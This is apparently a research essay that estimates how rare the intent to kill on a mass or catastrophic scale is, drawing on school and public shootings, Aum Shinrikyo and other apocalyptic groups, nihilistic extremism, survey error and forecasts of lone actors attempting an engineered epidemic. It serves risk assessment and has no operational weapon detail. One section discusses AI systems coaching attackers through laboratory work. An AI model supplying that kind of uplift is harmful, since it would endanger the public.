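The motives overlap, and most school attackers had more than one. Grievance was the most common motive among both school and public attackers. Pupils' grievances were usually about classmates, and often about bullying, while adults were angry about feuds, former partners or jobs. But in 45 of the 55 public attacks with a specific target, the attacker also harmed at least one random person.

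The two studies differ most in the share of attackers with a wish to kill, probably partly because they used different evidence. The researchers inferred this motive among pupils from signs such as a sadistic interest in violence or an expectation of pleasure in hurting people. Those signs appear in journals and interviews, which open sources often lack. In the study of public attacks, the motive was unknown in 18% of cases, so the true share among adults could be well above 7%.

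Applying 7% and 37% to the rate of 0.14 gives 0.01 to 0.05 people per million adult person-years who attack at least partly because they want to kill. This happens to match the range for lone-actor terrorism in rich countries. The 41 school attackers were all in or around grades 7 to 12, which have about 25 million pupils, so the rate of planned attacks was about 0.16 per million pupil-years. Only ten of the attacks harmed three or more people, a rate of 0.04 per million pupil-years.

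Seventeen of the 41 school attackers had a suicidal motive, but it was the main motive for only three and the sole motive for only one. In public mass shootings with four or more deaths, 42% of the attackers killed themselves, and police or bystanders killed another 18%. The threat of prison probably has little effect on attackers who expect to die.

Few of the pupils prepared for long. Only about half did anything observable beyond talking about the attack. Ten began preparing within a month of it, seven began one to six months before, and three began earlier. So about a quarter of the pupils are known to have started more than a month ahead, and not all of those will have worked steadily enough to meet Righetti's threshold of a month's serious effort. Ten pupils harmed three or more people, and they showed more than twice as many kinds of planning as the others, which suggests that persistence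 and a wish for many victims go together.

### Plots for each attack

A third Secret Service study, from 2021, examined 67 school attack plots from 2006 to 2018 that were foiled because somebody noticed them. That is about five foiled plots a year, compared with four completed school attacks. The 100 plotters were most often in conflict with classmates, like the pupils who did attack. Fox and his colleagues collected 194 cases of averted public mass shootings from 1999 to 2019, compared with 97 completed shootings in roughly the same period.

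The number of plots per attack depends on what counts as a completed attack. From 2000 to 2019 the FBI recorded 345 active shooter incidents, more than three times the number of public shootings with at least four deaths. Many of the 194 averted plots would presumably also have killed fewer than four people if carried out.

| Comparison | Known plots per completed attack |
|---|---|
| Averted plots and all active shooter incidents | 1.6 |
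| Averted school plots and all 41 school attacks | 2.3 |
| Averted plots and public shootings with four or more deaths | 3 |
| Averted plots and all active shooter incidents, with only four-death shootings as completed | 5.6 |
| Averted school plots and the ten school attacks that harmed three or more | 6 |

A reasonable range is therefore two to six known plots for each completed attack, with three as the best single figure. The ratio is somewhat higher if we count people instead of plots, because the 194 averted plots had 303 would-be attackers, or 1.6 each, while nearly all completed shootings had one. Plotters who recruit a friend give themselves away more often, which helps explain this difference.

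The range covers only plots that came to light, and it could be too high or too low. It could be too high because some of the averted plots were probably teenage fantasies that nobody would have carried out. It could be too low because some people gave up without telling anyone. In the University of Michigan's survey, roughly 0.6% of adults had at some point taken a gun to a place where they might carry out a shooting. Spread over thirty years of adult life, that is about 200 per million a year, or more than a thousand for every active shooter. Even if only one in a hundred of these people had been thinking of a massacre, there would be more than ten hidden cases for each attack.

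### Do attacks cause more attacks?

In April 1999, two students killed thirteen people and then themselves at Columbine High School in Colorado, and later attackers have studied them. All four school attackers who sought fame wanted to emulate earlier killers. A 16-year-old who stabbed or slashed twenty people chose to do it on the birthday of one of the Columbine attackers. Among the 173 public attacks, at least seven attackers had researched earlier ones. Cases like these show that attackers took a date, a style or an ambition from earlier ones, but they don't show that the attackers would have done nothing without those examples.

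Researchers have used statistics on the timing of attacks to test whether one attack prompts others. Towers and colleagues, whose 2015 study Fox summarises, fitted a self-exciting model, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. They concluded that school shootings and mass killings are contagious for about two weeks and that each leads to 0.2 to 0.3 further attacks on average.

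Fox and his colleagues object that this model contains no measure of publicity, although most mass killings get little. They tracked shootings from 2000 to 2018 and their coverage in 16 newspapers, the Associated Press and television news. Shootings strongly increased coverage, but coverage had little effect on the number of shootings in the following weeks. This is good evidence against short-term contagion through the news, but it does not rule out contagion through social media or over much longer periods, such as when a teenager is influenced by reading about Columbine twenty years later.

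If Towers and colleagues are right, a constant-rate model understates how much the number of attacks varies from year to year. Suppose each attack triggers n others on average, and each of those triggers n more. One spontaneous attack then leads to 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) attacks in total, which is 1.43 for n = 0.3. At an average of 3.7 attacks a year, the chance of a year without any is 2.5% if attacks are independent and about 7.5% with this much contagion. The variance of the yearly count roughly doubles, so years with many attacks are also more likely. Preventing an attack also prevents any others it would have triggered.

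Slower changes probably matter more. Fox finds that the rate of public mass shootings per head has doubled since the mid-1970s. In 2020 there were only two, both before the pandemic closed schools, cinemas and churches, and in 2021 there were eight. When a kind of attack has never succeeded, past data include no imitations of a success, so the rate after the first success could be much higher than any estimate based on earlier years.

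### Would they have used a larger weapon?

The Columbine attackers killed thirteen people but had planned to kill hundreds with bombs, which failed to explode. One of them wrote in his journal about wiping out humanity. The pair are the standard example of attackers whose means fell far short of their wishes, but there are others. One 16-year-old girl intended to kill as many people as she could and injured one. Better weapons seem to raise the death toll. Public mass shootings killed 38% fewer people in states that ban large-capacity magazines, although those states may differ in other ways. Duwe, Fox and colleagues estimate a 30% chance, with a range from 8% to 72%, of another attack before 2040 that kills at least 60 people, as the one in Las Vegas did in 2017.

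Wanting to kill more people than one manages to is still far from wanting to kill thousands. A 14-year-old hoped to "out-do my idols", but the record death tolls to beat were in the tens. Grievances are also mostly local. The man who shot five people dead in a newsroom in 2018 had thought about violence for three years and picked a date when he expected more staff to be there, but his quarrel was with one newspaper. Grand language is a poor guide to how many people an attacker wants to kill. A boy who called human civilisation an "unnatural system" in his suicide note stabbed a single police officer, hoping the officer would shoot him.

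People who plan to die in an attack do not fear punishment or being among the victims, and those fears would otherwise deter people from using a weapon they could not control. But somebody in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to spend a year on a difficult technical project. A gun suits such a person because it is available at once, and a larger weapon would attract the same people only if it were nearly as easy to get.

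The shooting data can be compared with the rates that Righetti assumes for attempts to make an epidemic virus. He assumes that, among people able to make one, about 0.3 per million laboratory biologists with a doctorate would try each year, along with 0.03 per million people with a science or engineering degree and 0.01 per million of the less trained. The American rate of public mass shootings, 0.018 per million, falls between the last two figures, even though making the virus would take far more work and the virus would kill people with whom the attacker has no quarrel. If only a quarter of those who want to kill begin more than a month ahead, as among the pupils, the range of 0.01 to 0.05 falls to between 0.002 and 0.012 per million. Including foiled plots would multiply this by two to six, and using the rate outside the United States would divide it by about seven. Righetti's figure for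 the less trained is therefore plausible only if a large share of these attackers would choose mass death over a massacre, and among the attackers whose motives are known, only those at Columbine fit that description.

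## How often do apocalyptic groups turn to mass killing?

A group can pool money and skills and keep a difficult project going for years, whereas people who shoot strangers in schools and shops mostly act alone, prepare briefly and use whatever weapon they can get. A few religious groups have also come to see mass death as desirable. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) lists "apocalyptic terrorists", who think that destroying the world will save it, among the types of people who might want to end humanity. The best-documented example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

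### Aum Shinrikyo

Much of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The researchers interviewed senior Aum members, some of them on death row.

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in 1984, and in his early sermons he forbade killing. He first taught that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could prevent the apocalypse. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he later taught that only members would survive it, and finally that the group should bring it about.

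Aum's violence began with the cover-up of an accidental death. In 1988 a member drowned during a ritual, and the leaders secretly burned the body because they were seeking legal recognition as a religion. A few months later they strangled the dead man's friend, who knew about it and wanted to leave. Asahara then taught that an enlightened person may kill people to save them from worse karma. In November 1989 members murdered a lawyer who represented the families of followers, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Asahara and 24 other members ran for parliament in February 1990, at a cost of about $7 million, and all lost. He concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving, and within weeks Aum was trying to make biological weapons.

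Aum had about 4,000 members at the end of 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts worldwide membership at about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and the group's assets at more than $1 billion. Bleek reports that about a dozen people, all from the inner circle, carried out the attacks and other serious crimes. That is roughly 0.1% of the Japanese membership. Around 100 members worked on the chemical plant, but most of the rank and file either did not know what the leaders were doing or believed Aum was preparing to defend itself.

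The leaders were well educated. They included a physician, a chemist with a master's degree, a physics graduate who had worked in industrial research, and a virologist who had left a doctoral programme. The chemical plant alone cost an estimated $30 million.

Even so, all of Aum's biological attacks failed. The group released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained a dangerous strain. The programme used bacteria, but the virologist in charge had no practical training with them, and the group moved to mass production without confirming that its product worked.

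The chemical programme got further. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were about to rule against Aum in a lawsuit. The judges survived, but eight other people died and about 200 were injured. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on subway trains in Tokyo and killed 13 people. The usual figure of more than 6,000 injured consists mainly of people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred had serious physical injuries.

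The toll could have been much higher. Aum had destroyed its stock of sarin that January, after newspapers reported traces of the chemical near its compound. In March the leaders learned that a police raid was coming and hurriedly made a weaker batch.

### What other groups wanted

Aum's leaders wanted to kill outsiders in large numbers. Most of the other groups that people compare with Aum did not.

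In 1984, leaders of the Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh who had a commune in rural Oregon, contaminated salad bars in a nearby town with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home and win a county election. The poisonings made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The group harmed far more people with a biological agent than Aum did, although its aim was much more modest, which suggests that a group's ambition is a poor guide to its competence.

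R.I.S.E. was hardly a religion, but it is one of the clearest known cases of intent to cause a catastrophe. Two college students in Chicago founded it around 1971 and planned to wipe out most of humanity with disease so that a small group could start again in harmony with nature. They later reduced the plan to poisoning the water of Midwestern cities. Two recruits went to the police, who made arrests in January 1972 before anyone was harmed.

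Other notorious groups killed mainly their own members. In 1978, 914 people died in the Peoples Temple's mass murder-suicide at Jonestown, Guyana, according to Encyclopedia.com's *New Religious Movements*. Gunmen from the group also shot dead a visiting US congressman and four people with him. The Order of the Solar Temple, active in Switzerland, France and Quebec, taught that death was a passage to another world. About 75 people died in its murders and suicides between 1994 and 1997, and many had not agreed to die. In March 1997, police in California found the bodies of 39 members of Heaven's Gate, according to CESNUR, a centre for research on new religions. The members had expected to leave their bodies and board a spacecraft.

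| Group | Aim | Were outsiders targets? | Known toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Bring on the apocalypse and destroy opponents | Yes, including random strangers | 21 dead in the two main sarin attacks |
| R.I.S.E., 1972 | Kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth | Yes, nearly everybody | None |
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Win a local election | Yes, but to make them ill | 751 ill |
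| Peoples Temple, 1978 | Die together rather than surrender to perceived enemies | A few visitors | 914 dead |
| Solar Temple, 1994–1997 | Pass to another world | Hardly any, mainly former members | About 75 dead |
| Heaven's Gate, 1997 | Pass to a higher level of existence | No | 39 dead |

A group's willingness to die for its beliefs, or even to kill fellow believers, is therefore weak evidence that it wants to kill the public. Only Aum and R.I.S.E. aimed to cause a catastrophe, and of the two, only Aum attacked anyone.

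### A rate per group and per member

To turn these cases into a rate, we need to know how many groups could have done the same. In *New Religious Movements*, Barker counts a movement as new if it became visible in its present form after the Second World War. Using that broad definition, she estimates there are 2,000 or more in the West and probably in the lower tens of thousands worldwide. The scholar Gordon Melton used a narrower definition and had information on nearly 1,000 in America. Estimates for Japan range from 800 to a few thousand.

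Melton and the sociologist David Bromley identified about twenty new religions involved in multiple homicide or suicide in the late twentieth century. The table is based on the assumptions that these cases occurred from 1970 to 1999 and that the number of groups worldwide stayed at 20,000.

| Events | Denominator | Rate per million group-years |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty groups with multiple homicides or suicides | 600,000 group-years worldwide | 33 |
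| The same twenty, as if all were Western | 60,000 group-years in the West | 330 |
| Two groups that poisoned the public (Aum and the Rajneeshees) | 600,000 group-years worldwide | 3 |
| Aum alone | 600,000 group-years worldwide | 1.7 |
| Aum alone | 30,000 group-years in Japan, with 1,000 groups | 33 |

The rate based on Aum is twenty times as high when we compare Aum only with other Japanese groups. Both figures are quite uncertain because they rest on one event. Seeing exactly one would not have been surprising if the expected number of groups like Aum over the period had been anywhere between 0.03 and 5.6, so the true rate could be about forty times lower or nearly six times higher.

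It would be better to calculate the rate among apocalyptic groups than among all new religions, but nobody seems to have counted apocalyptic groups. If one new religion in ten expects the world to end soon, the worldwide rate based on Aum rises from 1.7 to 17 per million group-years. Even groups with this belief rarely turn violent. *Cult Deaths* describes an evangelical group that predicted a nuclear disaster in 1962 and spent 42 days in fallout shelters. When the members came out and found the world intact, they kept their core beliefs and hurt nobody. *Godwin's Law and Jones' Corollary* criticizes the habit of judging new religions by Jonestown, because such an extreme case is a poor basis for prediction.

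Rates per member are even less certain. Barker warns that many movements hide or exaggerate their membership, that some people belong to several at once, and that the Church of Scientology counts everyone who has ever taken one of its courses. She cites estimates of at least 12 million adherents among tribal peoples and 10 to 20% of the Japanese population, or another 12 to 25 million people. A rough guess of 30 million members worldwide gives 900 million member-years over the thirty years.

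Aum's dozen active participants then give a rate of 0.013 per million member-years. That is near the bottom of the range of 0.01 to 0.05 for lone-actor terrorism in rich countries, so on this count members of new religions were no more likely than other people to attack strangers. If we divide the same dozen by the roughly 50,000 member-years that people in Japan spent in Aum, the rate is 240 per million, about 18,000 times as high. But nobody could have known in 1987 that Aum was the group to watch, so the higher rate could not have been used for prediction. The dozen also acted because one man told them to, so they were not independent cases, and with a different leader there would probably have been none.

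### Belief or outside pressure?

A better forecast would need to identify dangerous groups in advance, but scholars disagree about what makes a group dangerous. Bromley and Melton, in *Cults, Religion, and Violence*, treat violence as developing in the relationship between a movement and its opponents. Cimino (2002), in *Violence and new religions*, reports Bromley's view that objective measures predict violence badly because a group reacts to the assault it perceives. Some scholars go further and argue that cults and anti-cult campaigners radicalise each other. An essay collection listed in Radicalisation Research's *Violence and New Religious Movements* has a chapter on this idea, which it calls "reciprocal totalism".

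The deaths at Waco, Texas, are the best evidence that outside pressure matters. Federal agents raided the Branch Davidians, an apocalyptic Christian group, in February 1993 and then besieged them for seven weeks. The siege ended in a fire that killed 74 people, 23 of them children. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, writes in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* that the authorities used excessive force. There is little reason to think so many people would have died that year without the raid.

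Aum fits this explanation less well. Its leaders strangled the would-be defector in early 1989, when the authorities were paying them almost no attention. Hostility grew afterwards. The press ridiculed the group, and in one village where it bought land in 1990, shops refused to sell its members food and local authorities cut off their water. Danzig and colleagues think this conflict strengthened the belief in a conspiracy against Aum. But much of the hostility was a response to Aum's own conduct, and Asahara's doctor told the researchers that the group's activities simply followed Asahara's moods.

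Outside pressure isn't enough to make a group kill, because many new religions face lawsuits, angry parents and mocking journalists without killing anybody. Apocalyptic belief isn't enough either, as the group in the fallout shelters shows. Most plausibly, Aum's doctrine and its leader's authority made mass killing permissible, while outside events influenced the timing and the choice of victims.

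The dispute matters for policing because raids are dangerous if pressure causes violence, and the expectation of a raid did trigger the subway attack. But fear of the police also greatly hindered Aum. After police arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, the group dismantled its weapons facilities, and in 1995 it threw away its best sarin. Danzig and colleagues conclude that although the police were remarkably slow to act, their attention severely disrupted Aum's work without deterring the group.

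### What a group adds, and what it costs

Aum's greatest advantage over an individual was probably persistence. Righetti expects few lone plotters to last even a year, but Aum kept going for five years despite repeated failures.

Aum Shinrikyo carried out its killings partly by controlling its members. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, always assigned several people to a crime, and one of them later testified that each felt watched by the others and left it to somebody else to object. When a doctor in the group became depressed after the murder of a lawyer's family, Asahara had him locked for a month in a tiny cell where recorded sermons played day and night. The doctor told researchers that none of the later violence troubled him. Members who had taken part in crimes also found it harder to leave, because going to the police would mean confessing.

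But each additional person could also reveal the secret. Suppose that each insider has a 5% chance per year of defecting or letting it slip. One person then has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of keeping the secret for five years, while a group of twelve has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰). Aum beat these hypothetical odds partly by killing defectors and partly because the police overlooked strong clues, such as an Aum badge in the murdered lawyer's flat. R.I.S.E. had no comparable hold on its recruits and lasted only a few months.

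Secrecy also limited the skills available to Aum, because it could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a company can and had to choose from believers it already trusted. Rank depended more on devotion than on knowledge, so the virologist kept his programme despite its failures, and superiors who knew less chemistry overruled the best chemist. When one member warned that a truck built for an attack in 1993 would catch fire, his superior ignored him, and the truck caught fire during the attack.

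### Could a tool replace the colleagues?

An AI system with expert knowledge would ease this conflict between secrecy and skill, because a group could get help without recruiting a specialist who might report them. Righetti models a system that coaches people through laboratory work and planning an attack. In this scenario, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone actor starts an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. The six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

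One objection is that the missing skill may not be teachable in words. Danzig said at the launch of the Aum study that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Righetti's scenario accounts for this problem because it applies only if a controlled trial shows that an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates can do the laboratory work with the system's help. The disagreement is therefore about whether a given system passes such a test, which experiments can settle.

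Expert advice also probably would not have prevented Aum's mistakes. Its leaders ignored good advice they received, and an impatient person can ignore software just as easily. But Danzig and colleagues point out that secrecy kept Aum from getting a second opinion on why its attacks failed. A private adviser with no rank to protect might have told the leaders early on that their product was harmless.

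The strongest reason for doubt is that colleagues provide more than knowledge. Aum's members also supplied labour, money, land, front companies and the discipline to continue. A tool gives a lone attacker none of these directly, although it may reduce the labour and discipline an attack requires.

So very small groups that have commitment and money but lack a particular skill might gain the most from such a tool. It could have given Aum's inner circle the expertise in bacteriology they lacked without letting another person into the secret. And if the two founders of R.I.S.E. had not needed recruits, there might have been nobody to go to the police.

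## How rare is the intent to kill on a catastrophic scale?

Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E. show that catastrophic intent exists, but two groups in half a century are too few to show how common it is among individuals. Researchers have tried to estimate this in two indirect ways. One is to count the people whose beliefs could justify mass death and estimate how many of them would act. The other is to count the people who did something comparable, such as trying to get a biological weapon, and judge how many would have started an epidemic if they could.

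### Who might want to end humanity?

Torres complains that scholars of human extinction have studied the weapons and neglected the people who might use them. In one hypothetical world, nearly everybody can get a weapon able to destroy it, but everybody is peaceful. In another, there is a single such weapon within reach of a quarter of the population, but the people are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, although it has fewer weapons and fewer people with access. In the formula from the first section, the peaceful world has a larger N but an r close to zero.

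Torres's list excludes most terrorists and most governments because their goals require survivors. Four types of people remain. The first is apocalyptic terrorists, such as Aum's leaders. The second is future ecoterrorists, some of whom might see human extinction as the only way to save the biosphere. The third is negative utilitarians, who think morality should aim to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to call for destroying humanity, since nobody can suffer if nobody exists. The fourth is "idiosyncratic agents", such as school shooters, who simply want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Torres also lists machine superintelligence, which doesn't belong in a rate per person.

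A negative utilitarian should prefer a weapon that kills everybody to one that leaves survivors in misery, while Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. Both aims count as catastrophic intent because the threshold is thousands of deaths, not extinction.

A list of motives doesn't show how many people hold them. Torres later collected 15 case studies of people with such wishes, but Righetti thinks only about three are close to the kind of person he wants to count: Kaczynski, Aum's virologist and one of the Columbine attackers. None of the three was a negative utilitarian. Torres would reply that some types of people become dangerous only once the means are widely available, so their absence from the record proves little.

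### Nihilistic violent extremism

Since 2025, US law enforcement has used a category that sounds a lot like Torres's. The FBI defines nihilistic violent extremists, in a passage quoted by the law and national security website Lawfare, as people who commit crimes out of "hatred of society at large" and want to bring about its collapse through indiscriminate chaos. In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of this kind, up about 85% during the year, according to IANS's *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026). That is five to six cases per million American adults, more than a hundred times the yearly rate of lone-actor terrorism.

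Most of these cases probably have little to do with mass killing. They are investigations, not attacks or convictions, and they overlap with the FBI's work on 764, an online network whose members befriend children and blackmail them into harmful acts. The FBI says some participants in such networks want sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging.

The increase is hard to interpret too. If the number of pending cases rose by 85% to 1,474, there were about 800 at the start of the year. But NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from an American counterterrorism research centre, gives the FBI's figure for December 2025 as more than 350, so the FBI was probably counting different things. The FBI has also set up a dedicated unit for these cases, and the additional investigators will open more of them.

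The number of American plots barely increased in a year when investigations nearly doubled. *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026), from PERIL, a research lab that tracks extremism, lists 15 American plots and attacks in 2025 and 16 in 2026 up to mid-November. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) also lists 16 for 2025, or 22% of all the incidents it recorded, which makes nihilistic subcultures the most common motive that its researchers could identify. Outside the United States, plots rose from 21 to 53, though some of the rise may be because researchers have got better at finding them.

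The American figure for 2025 is about 0.06 per million adult person-years, slightly above the top of the range for lone-actor terrorism. Few of the people behind these plots seem to have been trying to bring down society. Of the 210 plots and attacks that PERIL has recorded worldwide since 2014, the authorities stopped about half, and the others killed 228 people, or roughly two each. Seventy per cent were aimed at schools. These attackers look much more like the school attackers in the Secret Service's studies than like Torres's world-destroyers.

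Analysts do not agree on what the label means. PERIL describes views ranging from denying that the phenomenon exists to including almost anybody who wants to cause widespread harm, and Europol acknowledges that the EU has no agreed definition. Just Security, another national-security site, calls the official American label flawed. The definition requires political, social or religious goals, yet 764 acts for mostly non-ideological reasons. According to PolitiFact, the researcher Zacharias Pieri thinks nihilistic extremists may have no clear objective and are "gamifying violence in real life". The FBI's caseload is therefore weak evidence of how many people want thousands of deaths.

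### Why surveys find too many would-be destroyers

Destructive feelings are common in surveys. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) ran eight surveys of 10,921 people in the United States. They measured the “need for chaos”, a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures. They theorise that it arises when people who seek status by intimidating others feel pushed to the margins of society. Such people may expect to do better amid conflict. Those with a strong need for chaos were willing to spread hostile rumours about politicians of both parties, whereas partisans preferred rumours that hurt the other side.

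The number of people with this need depends on the threshold used. *Burn it All Down*, a post on the political blog Outside the Beltway, puts the pure "burn it all down" group at 5%. *A "Need for Chaos" and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, an earlier version of the research, found that chaotic motivations had "some hold" in up to 40% of Americans. Even 5% would be about 13 million adults, more than 800,000 for each nihilistic plot in 2025.

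The scale also measures something different from catastrophic intent. The surveys tested whether people would share rumours, which takes no effort, not whether they would hurt anyone. And a person who wants to destroy the social order to rise in the next one needs other people to be left alive. Among Torres's types, only those who want collapse without extinction resemble such a person.

Careless survey answers can inflate estimates of support for political violence. Sean Westwood and colleagues examined this problem in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022). Existing estimates put support for partisan violence at 18.5%, but the median of the team's own estimates was 2.9%, according to Defusing American Anger's *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that the older surveys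 had no "I don't know" option, so people with no interest in politics picked an answer arbitrarily, and researchers counted four of the five possible answers as accepting violence.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Somebody who picks one of the five answers at random has an 80% chance of appearing to accept violence. If a share d of respondents answer this way and a share t of the rest really accept violence, the survey will report

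0.8 × d + (1 − d) × t.

If t is 2.9%, d needs to be only about 20% to produce a result of 18.5%, so one in five respondents answering at random could explain the whole gap.

Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, who had published some of the higher estimates, disagree, arguing that violent views vary with the partisan context in both teams' tests, so politics matters beyond a general tendency to aggression. Random answers would not vary with context, so this is a fair argument against treating the answers as pure noise, but it does not justify the 18.5% estimate. Later work also points towards lower figures. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports that Ryan Kennedy used AI to ask respondents follow-up questions and found far fewer supporters of political violence than recent polls had. When Wintemute and colleagues questioned the same people in 2024 and 2025, the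 share who thought violence justified for at least one political aim rose by three percentage points, but willingness to commit it hardly changed.

Random answers make a direct survey of catastrophic intent useless. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause an epidemic, and that 1% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question about it at random. The survey would get about 5,000 yes answers per million people, and all but one would be false. A sample the size of Petersen and colleagues' would most likely include no one who wants to cause an epidemic.

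### From beliefs to attempts

For his belief-based estimate, Righetti starts with everyone in the United States aged 15 to 64 and narrows the group step by step, rather than asking people about their intentions. The middle column below is the geometric mean of his low and high assumptions, the natural midpoint when two figures differ by a large factor.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
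| People aged 15 to 64 | 210 million | 210 million | 210 million |
| Share with beliefs that could justify an epidemic | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| Share of those who hold an extreme version | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| Yearly chance that an extremist acts violently | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Share of violent acts that are attempts at a pandemic | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| Attempts a year | 0.00035 | 0.1 | 28 |

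The middle column reproduces the medians of Righetti's simulation: about 330,000 believers, 27,000 extremists and 0.1 attempts a year. One attempt every ten years among 210 million people is one per 2.1 billion person-years, or about 0.0005 per million. The arithmetic is right, but several inputs are little more than guesses.

Righetti estimated that about 450,000 people, or 0.2% of adults, might tell a pollster that a pandemic would be a deserved punishment for humanity. He compared the size of online forums about misanthropy, deep ecology and the apocalypse with the size of forums for environmentalists and the far right, groups whose actual numbers he took from polls. That comparison gives one to four million for the misanthropes alone, so his estimate is already heavily discounted, presumably to exclude people who were joking.

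Righetti estimates the share with extreme views from data on other movements. About 8% of American Muslims said that suicide bombing in defence of Islam could be justified, and about 2% of Americans supported political murder. Righetti then multiplies this share by up to four because people with extreme beliefs are probably more inclined to extremism.

His range for the share who act violently roughly matches the rates he found among jihadists and the far right. At least 471 Americans joined foreign jihadist organisations between 2001 and 2017, or about one a year for every 6,300 supporters of suicide bombing. There was one far-right killing a year for every 650,000 supporters of political murder. The higher rate is a poor guide to misanthropes because they have no foreign army to join, and travelling to join one is quite different from working alone on a difficult project for a month.

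The least certain step is the assumption that 10% to 50% of violent acts by these extremists would be attempts to cause a pandemic. No data support it, and Righetti calls it highly uncertain. Kaczynski, the best-known person in the group, sent bombs. If the true share were 1%, the median estimate would fall from 0.1 attempts a year to about 0.004.

The belief-based rate could also be too low, because it counts only people with an ideology. Righetti gives the example of Thomas Crooks, who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 without a clear political motive and may have wanted mass violence and happened to choose a rally. People like Crooks could decide to cause an epidemic first and look for a justification later. Righetti therefore considers the rate more likely to be too low than too high.

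The average across all simulation runs is 0.46 attempts a year, more than four times the median, because a few combinations of high assumptions produce very large numbers. Expected misuse is an average, so 0.46 is the right figure for calculating it. Using 0.46 raises the belief-based rate to 0.002 per million person-years.

### From incidents to attempts

The incident route starts with attempts to get an unconventional weapon. The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Database records 581 such attempts. Of these, 263 succeeded, though a database of this kind will miss more failures than successes. Individuals made 48 of the attempts to get biological agents and succeeded in ten. Most of the 48 were for toxins, which are poisons that cannot spread between people. The other 13, over about thirty years, were for other biological agents.

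At least half of those whose education is known had a university degree, so Righetti counts six or seven of the 13 and divides by the roughly 21 million people with science or engineering degrees. The result is 0.01 per million person-years. Many of the 13 would have had no interest in an epidemic, but he assumes that cases missing from the database make up for them.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher who built a separate database for the project, asked which organisations would have tried to cause a pandemic if biology had made it feasible. For the period from 1970 to 2024, she found one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including R.I.S.E., al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. After adjusting for uncertainty and education, she estimated about 2.5 cases, or 0.002 per million person-years. All seven were groups, so this is only indirect evidence about lone actors.

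Righetti also looked at plots to assassinate a US president, a rare crime that requires planning and a very specific wish. Wikipedia lists 32 since the Second World War. He guesses that attempts to cause an epidemic are about as common, since they are probably rarer than the plots on record but more likely to go unrecorded. Torres's 15 case studies provide another check. If between 0.5 and 3 science graduates in a generation would try to cause an epidemic, the rate is 0.001 to 0.007 per million person-years.

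In a 2025 survey in which Righetti took part, Williams and colleagues asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, what share of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make a transmissible weapon to kill more than 10,000 people. The typical answer was about one in 100,000 for laboratory biologists with a doctorate and one in 10 million for people with less expertise. Two respondents said one in a thousand, which would mean 150 people a year among the biologists alone. Righetti finds such answers absurd and uses the survey only as an upper limit. That seems right, because even one in 10 million would mean two science graduates starting such a project every year.

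### Why the published rates disagree

Righetti's main text and appendix give different figures for some of the same evidence. The table shows both, along with recomputed values and figures for some more common kinds of violence, for comparison.

| Basis of the rate | Published, per million person-years | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, median | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Beliefs, mean | – | 0.002 |
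| Individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Groups that might have chosen an epidemic | 0.002 (appendix), 0.01 (main text) | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.0025 (appendix), 0.1 (main text) | 0.002 |
| Fifteen case studies of people who wished for mass death | 0.001 to 0.007 | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| Expert survey, people with less expertise | 0.1 | 0.1 |
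| Expert survey, laboratory biologists | 10 | 10 |
| **Conclusion of the appendix** | 0.001 | – |
| **Main model, science graduates** | 0.03 | about 0.003 |
| US public mass shootings | – | 0.018 |
| Lone-actor terrorism in rich countries | – | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| US nihilistic plots and attacks, 2025 | – | 0.06 |
| US serial killers, early 2010s and 1980s | 0.05 and 0.3 | 0.05 and 0.3 |

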